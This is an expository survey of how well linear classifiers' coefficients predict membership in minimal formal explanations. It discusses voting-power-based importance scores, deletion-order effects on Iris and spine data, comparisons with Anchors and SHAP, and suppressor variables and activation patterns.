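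Biradar and colleagues also justify each score with a list of properties that only that score fully satisfies. For the first two scores, the list includes the requirements that a feature's score must not fall when the set of explanations containing that feature grows, and that a feature in no explanation gets 0. The properties refer only to the explanations, and none requires a feature with a larger coefficient to get a higher score, so the reversal in the five-feature case is compatible with all of them.

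### Objections and replies

Létoffé and colleagues criticise the Holler-Packel score with a case of seven features and three minimal explanations. One explanation is the first feature alone. The other two both contain features 2 to 5, together with either feature 6 or feature 7. Features 2 to 5 score higher because they are in two explanations each and the first feature is in only one, although the first feature guarantees the decision on its own. A linear classifier with coefficients of 9, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 9 produces this pattern, so the coefficient of 9 gets half the score of a coefficient of 2. The Deegan-Packel and responsibility scores both rank the first feature highest, with a score of 1, and give features 2 to 5 scores of 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

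Létoffé and colleagues' objection to the responsibility score does not apply to linear classifiers. In their example, features 1 and 8 form one explanation, and feature 2 forms ten more, one with each pair of features from 3 to 7. Responsibility ranks feature 1 above feature 2, which they consider wrong. But no linear classifier has these explanations. Features 1 and 8 are sufficient together, and so are 2, 3 and 4. Regrouping these five features into 1, 2 and 3 and into 4 and 8 gives two insufficient sets. In a linear classifier the losses are additive, so regrouping leaves their total unchanged, and at least one of the new sets would have to be sufficient.

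Létoffé and colleagues find it harder to think of simple cases where the Deegan-Packel score is clearly unsatisfactory. The five-feature voting example seems to be one, at least for anyone who expects the feature with coefficient 20 to rank above those with coefficient 15.

A further objection applies to all three scores. Instead of asking which features guarantee a decision, one can ask which changes would reverse it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can reverse the decision if they change and the others stay put. Létoffé and colleagues use a small classifier to show that the two questions can lead to different rankings. It can be written with coefficients of 3, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 5, and every feature is 1:

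| Coefficient | Minimal explanations containing it (of 2) | Contrastive explanations containing it (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The feature with a coefficient of 3 comes first in one column but ties for last in the other, because it can reverse the decision without being combined with other features. The Deegan-Packel and responsibility scores do not reverse the order here, but each separates the top two features in one version and ties them in the other. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices give the same values for both questions. Létoffé and colleagues consider these two the most interesting, although computing them may require going through exponentially many sufficient sets, including those that aren't minimal.

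The main replies to such objections come from voting theory, where the argument is older. Felsenthal and Machover called a measure "pathological" if it can give a member with more votes less power than a member with fewer. Holler, whose voting index corresponds to the first of the three scores, answers that it is odd to judge a measure of power by whether it follows the votes if votes are a poor guide to power. Holler also suggests treating such a reversal as a warning that the voting rule or the question needs attention.

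In Holler's main example, a lake becomes polluted if the first of five people pollutes it or if at least three of the other four do. If all five pollute it, the first person is in one minimal set of culprits and each of the others is in three, which seems unfair to the others. But if we ask who kept a lake clean, the first person is in all six minimal sets and each of the others is in three. Holler suggests that the strange result for the polluted lake may mean that asking who polluted it was the wrong question.

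This defence is less convincing for classifiers. An approved applicant wants an explanation of the approval, and learning that the ranking looks better for refusals would not help. Holler also associates reversals with voting rules under which a coalition and its opponents can both lose, as happens with 50 votes against 50 in the five-feature example. That may be a defect in a parliament, which has to decide one way or the other, but a bank can reasonably refuse two applicants with opposite characteristics.

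Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* criticises Holler's index by distinguishing power as influence over the outcome from power as an expected share of a payoff. Features receive no payoff, so only the first kind of power has a clear counterpart in a classifier. The Holler-Packel score still has a straightforward meaning, because dividing it by the number of minimal explanations gives the chance that a randomly chosen one includes the feature.

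### Counting counterexamples

Scores that depend only on whether a set of features is sufficient ignore how many counterexamples an insufficient set leaves, which may be one or thousands. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore weights each contrastive explanation by the number of counterexamples it covers. One version of the score divides this number equally among the explanation's features.

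Their example has three features, and every pair is both a minimal explanation and a contrastive one, so all three features tie on the scores of Biradar and colleagues. But the first and second features together cover one counterexample, the first and third cover four, and the second and third cover two. The new scores for the three features are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so the third feature ranks first and the second ranks last. The classifier can be written as a linear one with a separate weight for each value of each feature, so both the tie and its resolution can occur with linear classifiers.

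Huang and colleagues compared the new scores with the Deegan-Packel score on several kinds of trained model. On data about repeat offending, the two often differed in their top features. Neither is fast to compute in general, since a decision can have exponentially many explanations of either kind. For two logistic regression models, the Deegan-Packel score took an average of about 0.05 seconds per decision. The new score, which has to estimate the numbers of counterexamples by sampling, took about 0.3 seconds.

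Which score to use remains unsettled. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write in *Dimensions of Power* that choosing an index for a given explanation task is an understudied problem. One index they examine scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone from the full set. In the loan example, it would give every feature 0, because no single feature can overturn the approval. They prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values always give some feature a non-zero score when adding features can never reduce the value of a set, a condition that sufficiency meets.

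### Features that never matter

A feature can have a positive loss and still be in no minimal explanation of a decision, like station 4 in the naive Bayes example. By the swap argument, if a feature is in some minimal explanation, then every feature with at least as large a loss is also in some minimal explanation. The features in no minimal explanation therefore have smaller losses than the rest, and the feature with the largest loss is always in at least one, unless the decision is the same for every input. This supports a weak version of the common reading of coefficients, because when the losses equal the coefficients, the same holds for the feature with the largest coefficient.

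Finding the cutoff can be difficult. When all the coefficients are positive, a feature with coefficient w matters for some input if a selection of the other coefficients adds up to less than the threshold but falls short by no more than w. Luxembourg, for example, would have mattered in the Council if some selection of the other members had exactly 11 votes. This was impossible because the other members all had even numbers of votes. With arbitrary coefficients, checking whether such a selection exists is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

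Bassan and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with yes/no features, testing whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete, both for a single input and for all inputs. One example is enough to show that a feature matters, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such example exists. Testing whether a feature is in *every* minimal explanation is easier, since it only requires comparing the feature's loss with the gap.

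The listing method finds each new explanation quickly, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because a feature absent from the first million explanations may appear in the next one.

The worst case is less of a concern if the coefficients are fairly small whole numbers, because a program can then keep a table of possible totals and update it one feature at a time. With 100 features and a threshold of 10,000, this takes about a million steps. But trained coefficients usually have many decimal places, and an exact table for them could be far too large.

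### Sets that suffice for every input

Each minimal explanation applies to one input. Bassan and colleagues also study sets of features that are sufficient for every input, meaning their values always determine the class. For the Council, the five members other than Luxembourg form such a set.

A single decision can have millions of minimal explanations, but only one minimal set of features suffices for every input. If two sets each suffice for every input, so do the features they share. Every feature outside the overlap is missing from at least one of the sets, so all of these features can be changed in two steps, one for each set, without affecting the class. The one minimal set consists of all the features that matter for at least one input.

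For a linear classifier, checking whether a set of features guarantees one decision only requires adding up how far the remaining features could move the score toward the other class. Checking whether the set suffices for every input is coNP-complete when the features are binary, and so is checking whether some set of a given size suffices. The free features must be unable to change the class for any combination of values of the fixed ones, and this condition can encode the subset-sum problem.

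For decision trees, by contrast, finding the smallest set of features for all inputs takes polynomial time, while finding a smallest explanation of one decision is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues take the result for linear models to support Molnar's earlier suggestion that a linear classifier's weights may help to interpret single decisions but not its overall behaviour.

The difficulty depends on the gaps between the allowed values. If every feature can vary continuously and independently within its range, and the score can be both above and below the threshold, then some input lies exactly on the boundary with room for every feature to increase or decrease. A small change to that input in any feature with a non-zero coefficient can change the class. Only features with a coefficient of zero never matter, so finding them only requires checking the list of coefficients. However, a continuous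 feature with a tiny coefficient may affect very few of the inputs that occur in practice.

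## What was found on trained classifiers

Worked examples show that coefficient order and minimal explanations can disagree, but not how often they disagree on classifiers trained on real data. Several research groups have computed minimal explanations for hundreds or thousands of real inputs. The most informative study is by Rocha Filho and colleagues, who also gave the two-feature counterexample. They published the coefficients of one of their trained classifiers and the number of explanations that contain each feature.

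### Six datasets

Rocha Filho and colleagues trained a linear support vector classifier on 70% of the records in each of six public datasets. Iris was the smallest, with four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and Sonar had the most features, with 60 readings for each of 208 echoes. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so differences in feature ranges could not affect the order of the coefficients.

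Each classifier had a reject option, with two thresholds chosen to minimise the error rate on decided inputs plus 0.24 times the share of inputs it abstained on. On a dataset about patients' spines, the classifier abstained on 48% of the test cases, which raised its accuracy from 76% on all cases to 90% on those it decided. On Iris it never abstained.

They then explained every record with the deletion procedure. On Sonar, the average explanation contained between 50 and 56 of the 60 readings, depending on the class. Because these explanations include almost every reading, inclusion is weak evidence that a reading is important. Iris is more informative because its explanations are short.

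### Explanations of iris flowers

The Iris classifier separates the species setosa (the negative class) from two other species. Its features are the length and width of a flower's petals and of its sepals, the leaf-like parts around the petals.

| Feature | Coefficient | Explanations containing it, other species (of 100) | Explanations containing it, setosa (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
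| Sepal width | −1.42 | 28 | 49 |
| Petal length | 2.19 | 100 | 50 |
| Petal width | 1.80 | 92 | 50 |

In both classes the totals follow the size of the coefficients, apart from a tie between the two petal measurements for setosa.

These counts, together with the average sizes of the explanations, are enough to work out what the individual explanations were. For the other species the average size was 2.2 features with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is possible only if every explanation had two or three features. That leaves one way to reach the totals:

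| Class | Features in the explanation | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Other species | Petal length, petal width | 72 |
| Other species | Petal length, petal width, sepal width | 20 |
| Other species | Petal length, sepal width | 8 |
| Setosa | Petal length, petal width, sepal width | 49 |
| Setosa | Petal length, petal width, sepal length | 1 |

In 141 of the 150 cases (94%), the explanation consists of exactly the two or three features with the largest coefficients. In the other nine, the explanation leaves out a feature with a larger coefficient than one it includes.

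Rocha Filho and colleagues give the measurements of the one exceptional setosa flower. Its score is −0.544, so its gap is 0.544, and the worst case is now a rise in the score:

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Worst value | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.87 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.818 |
| Sepal width | −1.42 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Petal length | 2.19 | 0.051 | 1 | 2.077 |
| Petal width | 1.80 | 0.083 | 1 | 1.649 |

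Three of the losses are larger than the gap, so by the omission rule every explanation must contain those three features. The loss for sepal width is smaller than the gap, so sepal width can be left out. This flower therefore has only one minimal explanation, which any order of deletion would find. Sepal width has a larger coefficient than sepal length, but its loss is smaller because this flower's sepals are already almost as narrow as the range allows. The two-feature example is the same kind of case.

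For the eight exceptions among the other species, the explanations include sepal width but not petal width, even though petal width has the larger coefficient. If the procedure tested the features in the dataset's order, it must have freed sepal length, failed to free sepal width as well, and later freed petal width. In that case, petal width had a smaller loss than sepal width in all eight flowers.

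### How the order of deletion affects the counts

The dataset lists sepal length first, then sepal width, petal length and petal width. The two sepal features happen to have the smallest coefficients. A procedure that follows this order tries to remove these two first, which favours agreement between the explanations and the coefficients.

The effect is easy to see on an average flower. The table applies the published coefficients to the average measurements of setosa and of the other two species together:

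| | Average setosa | Average of the other species |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.17 | 1.82 |
| Loss, sepal length | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Loss, sepal width | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Loss, petal length | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| Loss, petal width | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| Explanation, listed order | Sepal width and both petal measurements | Both petal measurements |
| Explanation, reverse order | Sepal length and both petal measurements | Sepal width and petal length |

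For the average setosa flower, either sepal measurement can be free, but not both, because their losses total 1.55. The procedure frees whichever it tries first. If most setosa flowers resemble the average one, the counts of 1 for sepal length and 49 for sepal width mainly reflect the order of the columns in the data, and reversing the columns could nearly swap them.

When features are deleted in the reverse order, the explanations of both average flowers no longer follow the order of the coefficients. The 94% agreement therefore applies to one classifier and one order of deletion, and a different order might have given a much lower figure. Both petal measurements are in every explanation of the average setosa flower, whatever the order of deletion, because each has a loss larger than that flower's gap.

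Other researchers have also found that the order in which features are deleted affects the size of explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, looked for probabilistic explanations of naive Bayes classifiers, assuming that every value of a free feature is equally likely. They started from an ordinary minimal explanation and deleted features in increasing order of loss. In preliminary tests, deleting features in label order gave longer explanations.

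Izza and Marques-Silva also report that explanations get shorter when the prediction only has to hold with high probability. On census data with 13 features, ordinary explanations of predictions about whether a person has a high income had 6.8 features on average. When they aimed for at most four features and required the prediction to hold with a probability of 95%, the average fell to 3.9.

Researchers who explain neural networks choose the order of deletion carefully for the same reason. *Explaining, Fast and Slow (2025)* compares three orders on images of handwritten digits. Going through the pixels from first to last gave larger explanations than ranking them by the network's sensitivity to each one or by their Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations (2024)* describes a further improvement, which ranks features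 by bounds on the network's output when each feature moves within the allowed range. This is similar to ranking a linear classifier's features by worst-case loss.

Explanations can also be used in later analysis, where the order affects more than a count. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) explains a linear classifier that assigns scientific papers to topics. The classifier adds up the words of a paper and of papers up to two citation links away. A word's coefficient is its weight for the topic times a factor for how strongly the paper containing it is connected to the paper being classified, so a word with a large weight can have a small coefficient if it comes from a weakly connected paper.

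The procedure again deleted features in a fixed order. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, the average explanation had 67 pairs of a paper and a word. Half had 32 or fewer, and the longest had 2,426. Cavalcante and Rocha then trained a decision tree on the explanations to obtain general rules about the classifier, and these rules agreed with the classifier on 90.7% of the test papers. A different deletion order would have changed the explanations and possibly the rules. No single order is sure to give the shortest explanation on Cora, because it has seven topics and each pair has a separate loss against every rival topic.

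### A patient on whom the classifier abstained

The second case that Rocha Filho and colleagues present looks like the iris exception but has a different cause. It comes from the spine data, which has six measurements of each patient's pelvis and lower back. The classifier abstains when the score lies between −0.333 and 0.840. One patient's score is 0.583, so it can rise by up to 0.257 or fall by up to 0.916 before the classifier stops abstaining.

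| Measurement | Coefficient | Value | Largest rise in score | Largest fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pelvic incidence | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.183 |
| 2. Pelvic tilt | 1.98 | 0.42 | 1.138 | 0.839 |
| 3. Lumbar lordosis angle | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.239 | 0.618 |
| 4. Sacral slope | −0.32 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.260 |
| 5. Pelvic radius | −3.43 | 0.72 | 2.467 | 0.963 |
| 6. Grade of vertebral slippage | 2.44 | 0.15 | 2.061 | 0.374 |

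The published explanation includes the sacral slope but leaves out the lordosis angle, which has the larger coefficient. Rocha Filho and colleagues present this as another sign that coefficients are misleading.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because this patient has two minimal explanations. The score is 0.257 below the upper threshold. The lordosis angle can raise it by 0.239 and the sacral slope by 0.065, so an explanation can omit either one, but not both, because together they can raise it by 0.304. Each of the other four measurements could push the score over the threshold by itself, so both explanations contain those four, plus either the slope or the lordosis angle. The procedure evidently tried the lordosis angle first and dropped it. Had it tried the slope first, it would have kept the lordosis angle, which has the larger coefficient.

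With ranges of width 1, no explanation of an abstention can leave out a feature whose absolute coefficient exceeds the width of the band. The same limit applies to all the free features together. Their rises must fit above the score and their falls below it, so their absolute coefficients can add up to no more than that width, here 1.173. Three consequences follow for this classifier:

- Pelvic tilt, pelvic radius and the grade of slippage have coefficients above 1.173, so they are in every explanation of all 139 abstentions in the data.
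- The lordosis angle and the sacral slope have coefficients that add up to 1.181, so no explanation of an abstention can leave out both.
- Pelvic incidence and the sacral slope are the only two measurements that an explanation could leave out together.

The analysis above treats the measurements as independent, but pelvic incidence is the sum of pelvic tilt and sacral slope. An explanation that fixes incidence and tilt therefore also fixes the slope. A check that accounted for this would allow both the lordosis angle and the sacral slope to be removed, leaving an explanation with four features. The slope would drop out because incidence and tilt determine it, regardless of its coefficient or the order of deletion.

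### Smallest explanations on ten datasets

Deleting features in a poor order can leave an explanation longer than necessary. Computing a smallest explanation avoids this problem. Fernandes and Rocha computed smallest explanations for logistic regression classifiers with a reject option, trained on ten datasets with all features scaled from 0 to 1. Their method, MINABRO, uses largest-loss-first for classified inputs and an integer program for rejected ones.

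A small case shows why sorting is not enough for abstentions. Suppose a score can rise by 4 or fall by 4 before the classifier stops abstaining, and three features have the same absolute coefficient, 4:

| Feature | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The smallest explanation fixes C alone. A and B can be free together, since their rises add up to 4 and so do their falls, but C cannot be free with either of them. C looks safest to free because its larger loss is only 2, but a method that freed it first would have to fix both A and B. Sorting by coefficient does not help, since all three coefficients are equal.

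The integer program avoids this trap because it chooses all the free features at once.

Fernandes and Rocha compared the results with those of the deletion procedure and Anchors. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation for seven of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Decided: MINABRO | Decided: deletion | Decided: Anchors | Rejected: MINABRO | Rejected: deletion | Rejected: Anchors |
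|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 8 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 2.49 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.33 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.15 | 7.44 | 2.63 | 6.84 | 6.61 | 2.79 |
| Credit card | 29 | 15.76 | 20.33 | 0.19 | 17.33 | 20.44 | 7.56 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 28.20 | 30.19 | 1.24 | 44.03 | 48.89 | 2.17 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.33 | 52.44 | 2.72 | 39.33 | 48.80 | 2.04 |
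| MNIST (digits 3 and 8) | 784 | 253.2 | 361.3 | 0.16 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 0.00 |

Deletion and MINABRO give the same guarantee, so the difference in the size of their explanations shows how many features an unhelpful order adds. It adds about ten features per explanation on Sonar and more than a hundred pixels for decided images on the digits. For one rejected image, deletion fixed 495 of the 784 pixels and MINABRO fixed 417. Some of the fixed pixels lay outside the strokes of the digit, where a person would not look for a reason to doubt which digit it is.

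In the table, the supposedly smallest explanations for the rejected heart patients are longer on average than those from deletion. This is impossible if both methods explained the same patients under the same conditions, in which case the averages must contain a numerical or reporting error. The averages for rejected inputs in the diabetes and digit data also rest on only three cases each, and the one for credit cards on nine.

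Explanations of abstentions were longer than those of decisions on most datasets. Fernandes and Rocha attribute this to an abstention having to meet two conditions. The width of the band also matters. On the diabetes data the band is only 0.08 wide, so a feature with a coefficient above 0.08 can never be left out, and every explanation of an abstention included all eight features. Inclusion in such an explanation therefore doesn't distinguish a feature with a coefficient of 0.1 from one with a coefficient of 5.

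The breast cancer classifier is the opposite extreme. Its band is 0.98 wide, and two features were enough to explain every abstention. The absolute coefficients of the 28 free features therefore add up to at most 0.98, and the other two features presumably largely determine its output, so the coefficients and the explanations probably agree well. On the same data, the support vector classifier that Rocha Filho and colleagues trained had explanations of 22 to 27 features on average. Two classifiers for the same task can thus have explanations of very different lengths, depending on how training spread the weight over the features.

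MINABRO was also fast, although integer programs are hard to solve in the worst case. On nine of the ten datasets, it took less than 6 milliseconds per explanation, even for abstentions. On the digits, it took 23 milliseconds for decided images and 167 for rejected ones. Deletion took more than a minute on the same images, and Anchors took four to five minutes.

The comparison understates how fast deletion can be, because the version tested calls a linear-programming solver for every feature. When features vary independently, each check needs only an addition and a comparison for each threshold. A deletion program that did this would also be fast, though its explanations could still be longer than necessary.

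### Comparisons with Anchors and SHAP

Anchors produced much shorter explanations than the exact methods on most of the ten datasets, but its explanations have a weaker guarantee. Fernandes and Rocha set it to find rules that preserve the prediction at least 95% of the time when the other features vary at random. On the credit card data, where one class is very rare, a rule with no conditions often meets that standard, which is how the average explanation length can fall to 0.19 features. For the digits, Fernandes and Rocha suspect that random sampling failed to find any useful rule, so Anchors fell back on an empty one.

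Results for Anchors also vary widely between studies. On Sonar, Rocha Filho and colleagues found that Anchors' explanations contained 51 to 58 of the 60 features on average, slightly more than the exact ones. Fernandes and Rocha report 2 to 3 features on the same data. The classifiers were different, and perhaps the settings were too, but such a large difference makes it hard to generalize from either comparison. In the earlier study, Anchors' explanations were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the exact ones, even within one dataset. For the two classes of wine, they averaged 13.0 and 2.8 features, compared with 7.4 and 7.0 for deletion.

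When Marques-Silva and colleagues tested whether Anchors and SHAP pick the features that are common in minimal explanations, they used the census data and Spambase and worked in three steps:

1. List all minimal explanations of a decision and rank the features by how many contain them.
2. If Anchors gives an explanation with k features, take the k most common features. For SHAP, which gives every feature a number, take the five most common and the five to which SHAP gives the most weight.
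3. Count how many of the method's features are among the common ones.

Both methods did well on most decisions, but two details of the test make the success rates hard to interpret. When several features tied for last place, the researchers counted all of them as common, which made success easier. They also left out decisions with too many explanations to list, and the ranking may be least clear for those decisions.

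The comparison with SHAP is one of the more relevant ones available for the question of coefficient size, although Marques-Silva and colleagues concede that applying SHAP to a linear classifier may seem pointless, since its weights are already known. SHAP compares each feature's contribution with its average, so the good results suggest that features with unusually large contributions also tend to be common in minimal explanations. The results are weaker evidence about coefficients, because a contribution also depends on the feature's value in the instance being explained.

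The exact method found one explanation in a few tens of microseconds, while Anchors took 1.55 seconds on average and SHAP took almost 100 seconds. The older decision-diagram method converted only 9 of the 37 classifiers within its limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also compares explanations for photographs of traffic signs with the area that people had marked as the sign. In its own explanations, 93% of the features lay within that area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is evidence that a guaranteed explanation can pick out meaningful features, but the classifier was a neural network with no single coefficient per pixel.

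### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have directly measured how well the rank of a coefficient predicts whether its feature is in a minimal explanation. Rocha Filho and colleagues come closest with their Iris counts. They report that cases like their two examples occurred in other datasets, but not how many. Fernandes and Rocha report how many features the explanations contain, but not which ones.

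Other researchers have recorded which features occur in explanations, but compared the results with LIME and SHAP rather than with coefficients. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation (2023)* defines a feature's importance for a decision as the share of minimal explanations that contain it, and reports that LIME and SHAP often fail to match this share. Biradar and colleagues made the same comparison using their own counting scores.

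The share of explanations that contain a feature is a good basis for the missing test because it does not depend on the order of deletion. For linear classifiers, the method of Marques-Silva and colleagues can list the explanations quickly, unless there are too many to list in full. A researcher could compute the share for every feature and every input of a trained classifier, then check how closely it follows the absolute coefficients and the losses. The test should include classifiers with many features and report cases where nearly all features are in every explanation, since no ranking can do well or badly in those cases.

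The two average iris flowers suggest what such a test might find. The average setosa flower has two minimal explanations. The average flower of the other species has three: petal length and petal width; petal length and sepal width; and petal width, sepal length and sepal width.

| Feature | Absolute coefficient | Share of explanations, average setosa | Share of explanations, average of the other species |
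|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length | 2.19 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Petal width | 1.80 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sepal width | 1.42 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sepal length | 0.87 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

For these two flowers, a feature with a larger coefficient appears in at least as many explanations as one with a smaller coefficient, but most features with different coefficients appear in the same number. The exceptional setosa flower doesn't follow this pattern, because its only explanation contains sepal length but not sepal width, which has the larger coefficient.

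## What coefficients say about the data

A classifier can give a large coefficient to a feature that has no relation to the true label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two sensors used to record brain activity. One sensor picks up the signal of interest mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the signal, so the best linear classifier has coefficients of 1 and −1. Judged by coefficient size, the two sensors are equally important, but the second sensor alone provides no information about the signal.

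### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like the heartbeat reading a suppressor variable, because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it compares each patient's blood pressure with the normal level for that age. Age then gets a nonzero coefficient, although the disease is equally common at every age.

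A suppressor can even have the larger coefficient. In another example from the 2013 paper, the average of one feature differs between the classes and the average of the other does not:

| | Informative feature | Suppressor | Both, weighted by their coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 2 | |
| Correlation with the class | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The noise in the informative feature tends to be about −2 times the suppressor's value, so adding twice the suppressor cancels much of it, reducing the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. Standardising the coefficients would put the informative feature first, with 1.81 against 0.77 for the suppressor, but 0.77 is still large for a feature unrelated to the class.

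Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the coefficients of the best classifier for a general case of this kind. The suppressor's coefficient divided by the informative feature's is

−c × s_1 / s_2

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. The ratio has no upper limit. If a suppressor varies very little, the classifier needs a very large coefficient to cancel noise with it.

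### The noise sensor in minimal explanations

The problem remains with minimal explanations. Suppose the signal is either 1 or −1 and the noise lies between −2 and 2. The mixed sensor then ranges from −3 to 3 and the noise sensor from −2 to 2. The score is the mixed reading minus the noise reading, which equals the signal, so the classifier is always correct.

If the signal is 1 and the noise is −2, the sensors read −1 and −2. The score is 1, and so is the gap:

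| Sensor | Coefficient | Reading | Worst allowed reading | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Noise | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Each sensor's loss is larger than the gap, so the only minimal explanation contains both sensors. This explanation is correct about the classifier, but it does not show which features are related to the label. The noise sensor has the larger loss even though it is unrelated to the label.

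Restricting the check to pairs of readings that can really occur does not help with this case. A mixed reading of −1 could still come from a signal of 1 with noise of −2 or from a signal of −1 with noise of 0, and only the noise sensor's reading distinguishes the two.

If the noise is equally likely to take any value in its range, the mixed sensor is in every minimal explanation and the noise sensor is in 75% of them. The noise sensor's share falls to 50% when the check excludes impossible inputs, because any mixed reading above 1 must then come from a signal of 1. Inclusion in explanations therefore separates the two sensors slightly better than their coefficients do, but a feature with no relation to the label still appears in at least half of the explanations.

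### From coefficients to activation patterns

In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a linear classifier, calculates the signal from the features. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in the features. They prove that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model, provided that the part of the data the forward model leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the extracted signals:

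A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

W contains the coefficients, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The columns of A are called activation patterns. For a classifier with a single score, the formula reduces to one number per feature:

a_j = Cov(x_j, score) / Var(score)

This is how much feature j rises on average when the score rises by 1. A coefficient describes the opposite direction, from the feature to the score.

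For the two sensors, the score has a variance of 1. If the noise is spread evenly over its range, the mixed reading has a variance of 7/3, the noise reading has a variance of 4/3, and their covariance is also 4/3. The activation pattern is then

- Mixed sensor: 1 × 7/3 − 1 × 4/3 = 1
- Noise sensor: 1 × 4/3 − 1 × 4/3 = 0

The noise sensor correctly gets zero. In the example with coefficients of 1 and 2, the suppressor's activation is zero as well.

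If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's activation is proportional to its coefficient times its variance, so coefficients can be compared directly if the variances are also equal. Haufe and colleagues say that features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

Activation patterns also have limitations. For a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label. With two classes, this amounts to comparing the feature's averages in the two classes, which requires no classifier. For other classifiers, the quality of the pattern depends on the quality of the score. If the classifier removes the noise imperfectly, features that contain only noise will covary with the score and appear in the pattern.

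Haufe and colleagues also explain when each kind of model is useful. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function needs to know where the signal comes from, and large coefficients could point to the wrong tissue. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to read the signal accurately, and the coefficients suit that purpose.

### Tests with known ground truth

To test coefficients and other measures of importance, researchers create artificial data in which they have placed the signal themselves. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 features arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression classifiers and measured how closely various estimates matched the true signal pattern, with 1 as a perfect match:

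| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Coefficients, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Coefficients, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero | 0.65 |
| Coefficients, with a penalty on their squares | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each feature with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each feature with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the classifiers had large coefficients in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. Penalties improved the match between the coefficients and the signal but did not remove this error, even when they left only a few non-zero coefficients. A classifier that uses few features may still need a suppressor.

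The simulated data follow the linear forward model that activation patterns assume, so the test favours them. Haufe and colleagues also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes on the head of a resting person, for which the true sources were unknown. Each of five activation patterns closely matched what a single electrical source in the brain could produce, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The corresponding coefficients had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. These coefficients came from a method that separates brain rhythms, but they have the same role as a classifier's.

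Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used a similar design to test explanation methods on linear classifiers. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. For each method, they measured how well its importance scores separated the pixels with signal from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

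At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but many of the explanations were poor. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, while activation patterns and methods derived from them came close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only disturbance, than to the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

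Anchors, the tested method most similar to minimal explanations, also did badly. Its short lists give no importance to most of the signal pixels, which put it at a disadvantage. Wilming and colleagues therefore added a second measure that mainly penalises wrongly highlighted pixels. On that measure the gap narrowed, but the ranking of the methods stayed similar. Wilming and colleagues did not test exact minimal explanations.

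Later studies mostly use XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial image tasks in which the classifier must tell a T-shaped block from an L-shaped one. Smooth, correlated backgrounds turn some background pixels into suppressors. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the correlations before training would improve the explanations. They combined 16 explanation methods with five transformations, four of which make the features uncorrelated, and trained both linear classifiers and neural networks. On average, the three best transformations made the explanations almost as good as those for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied by method.

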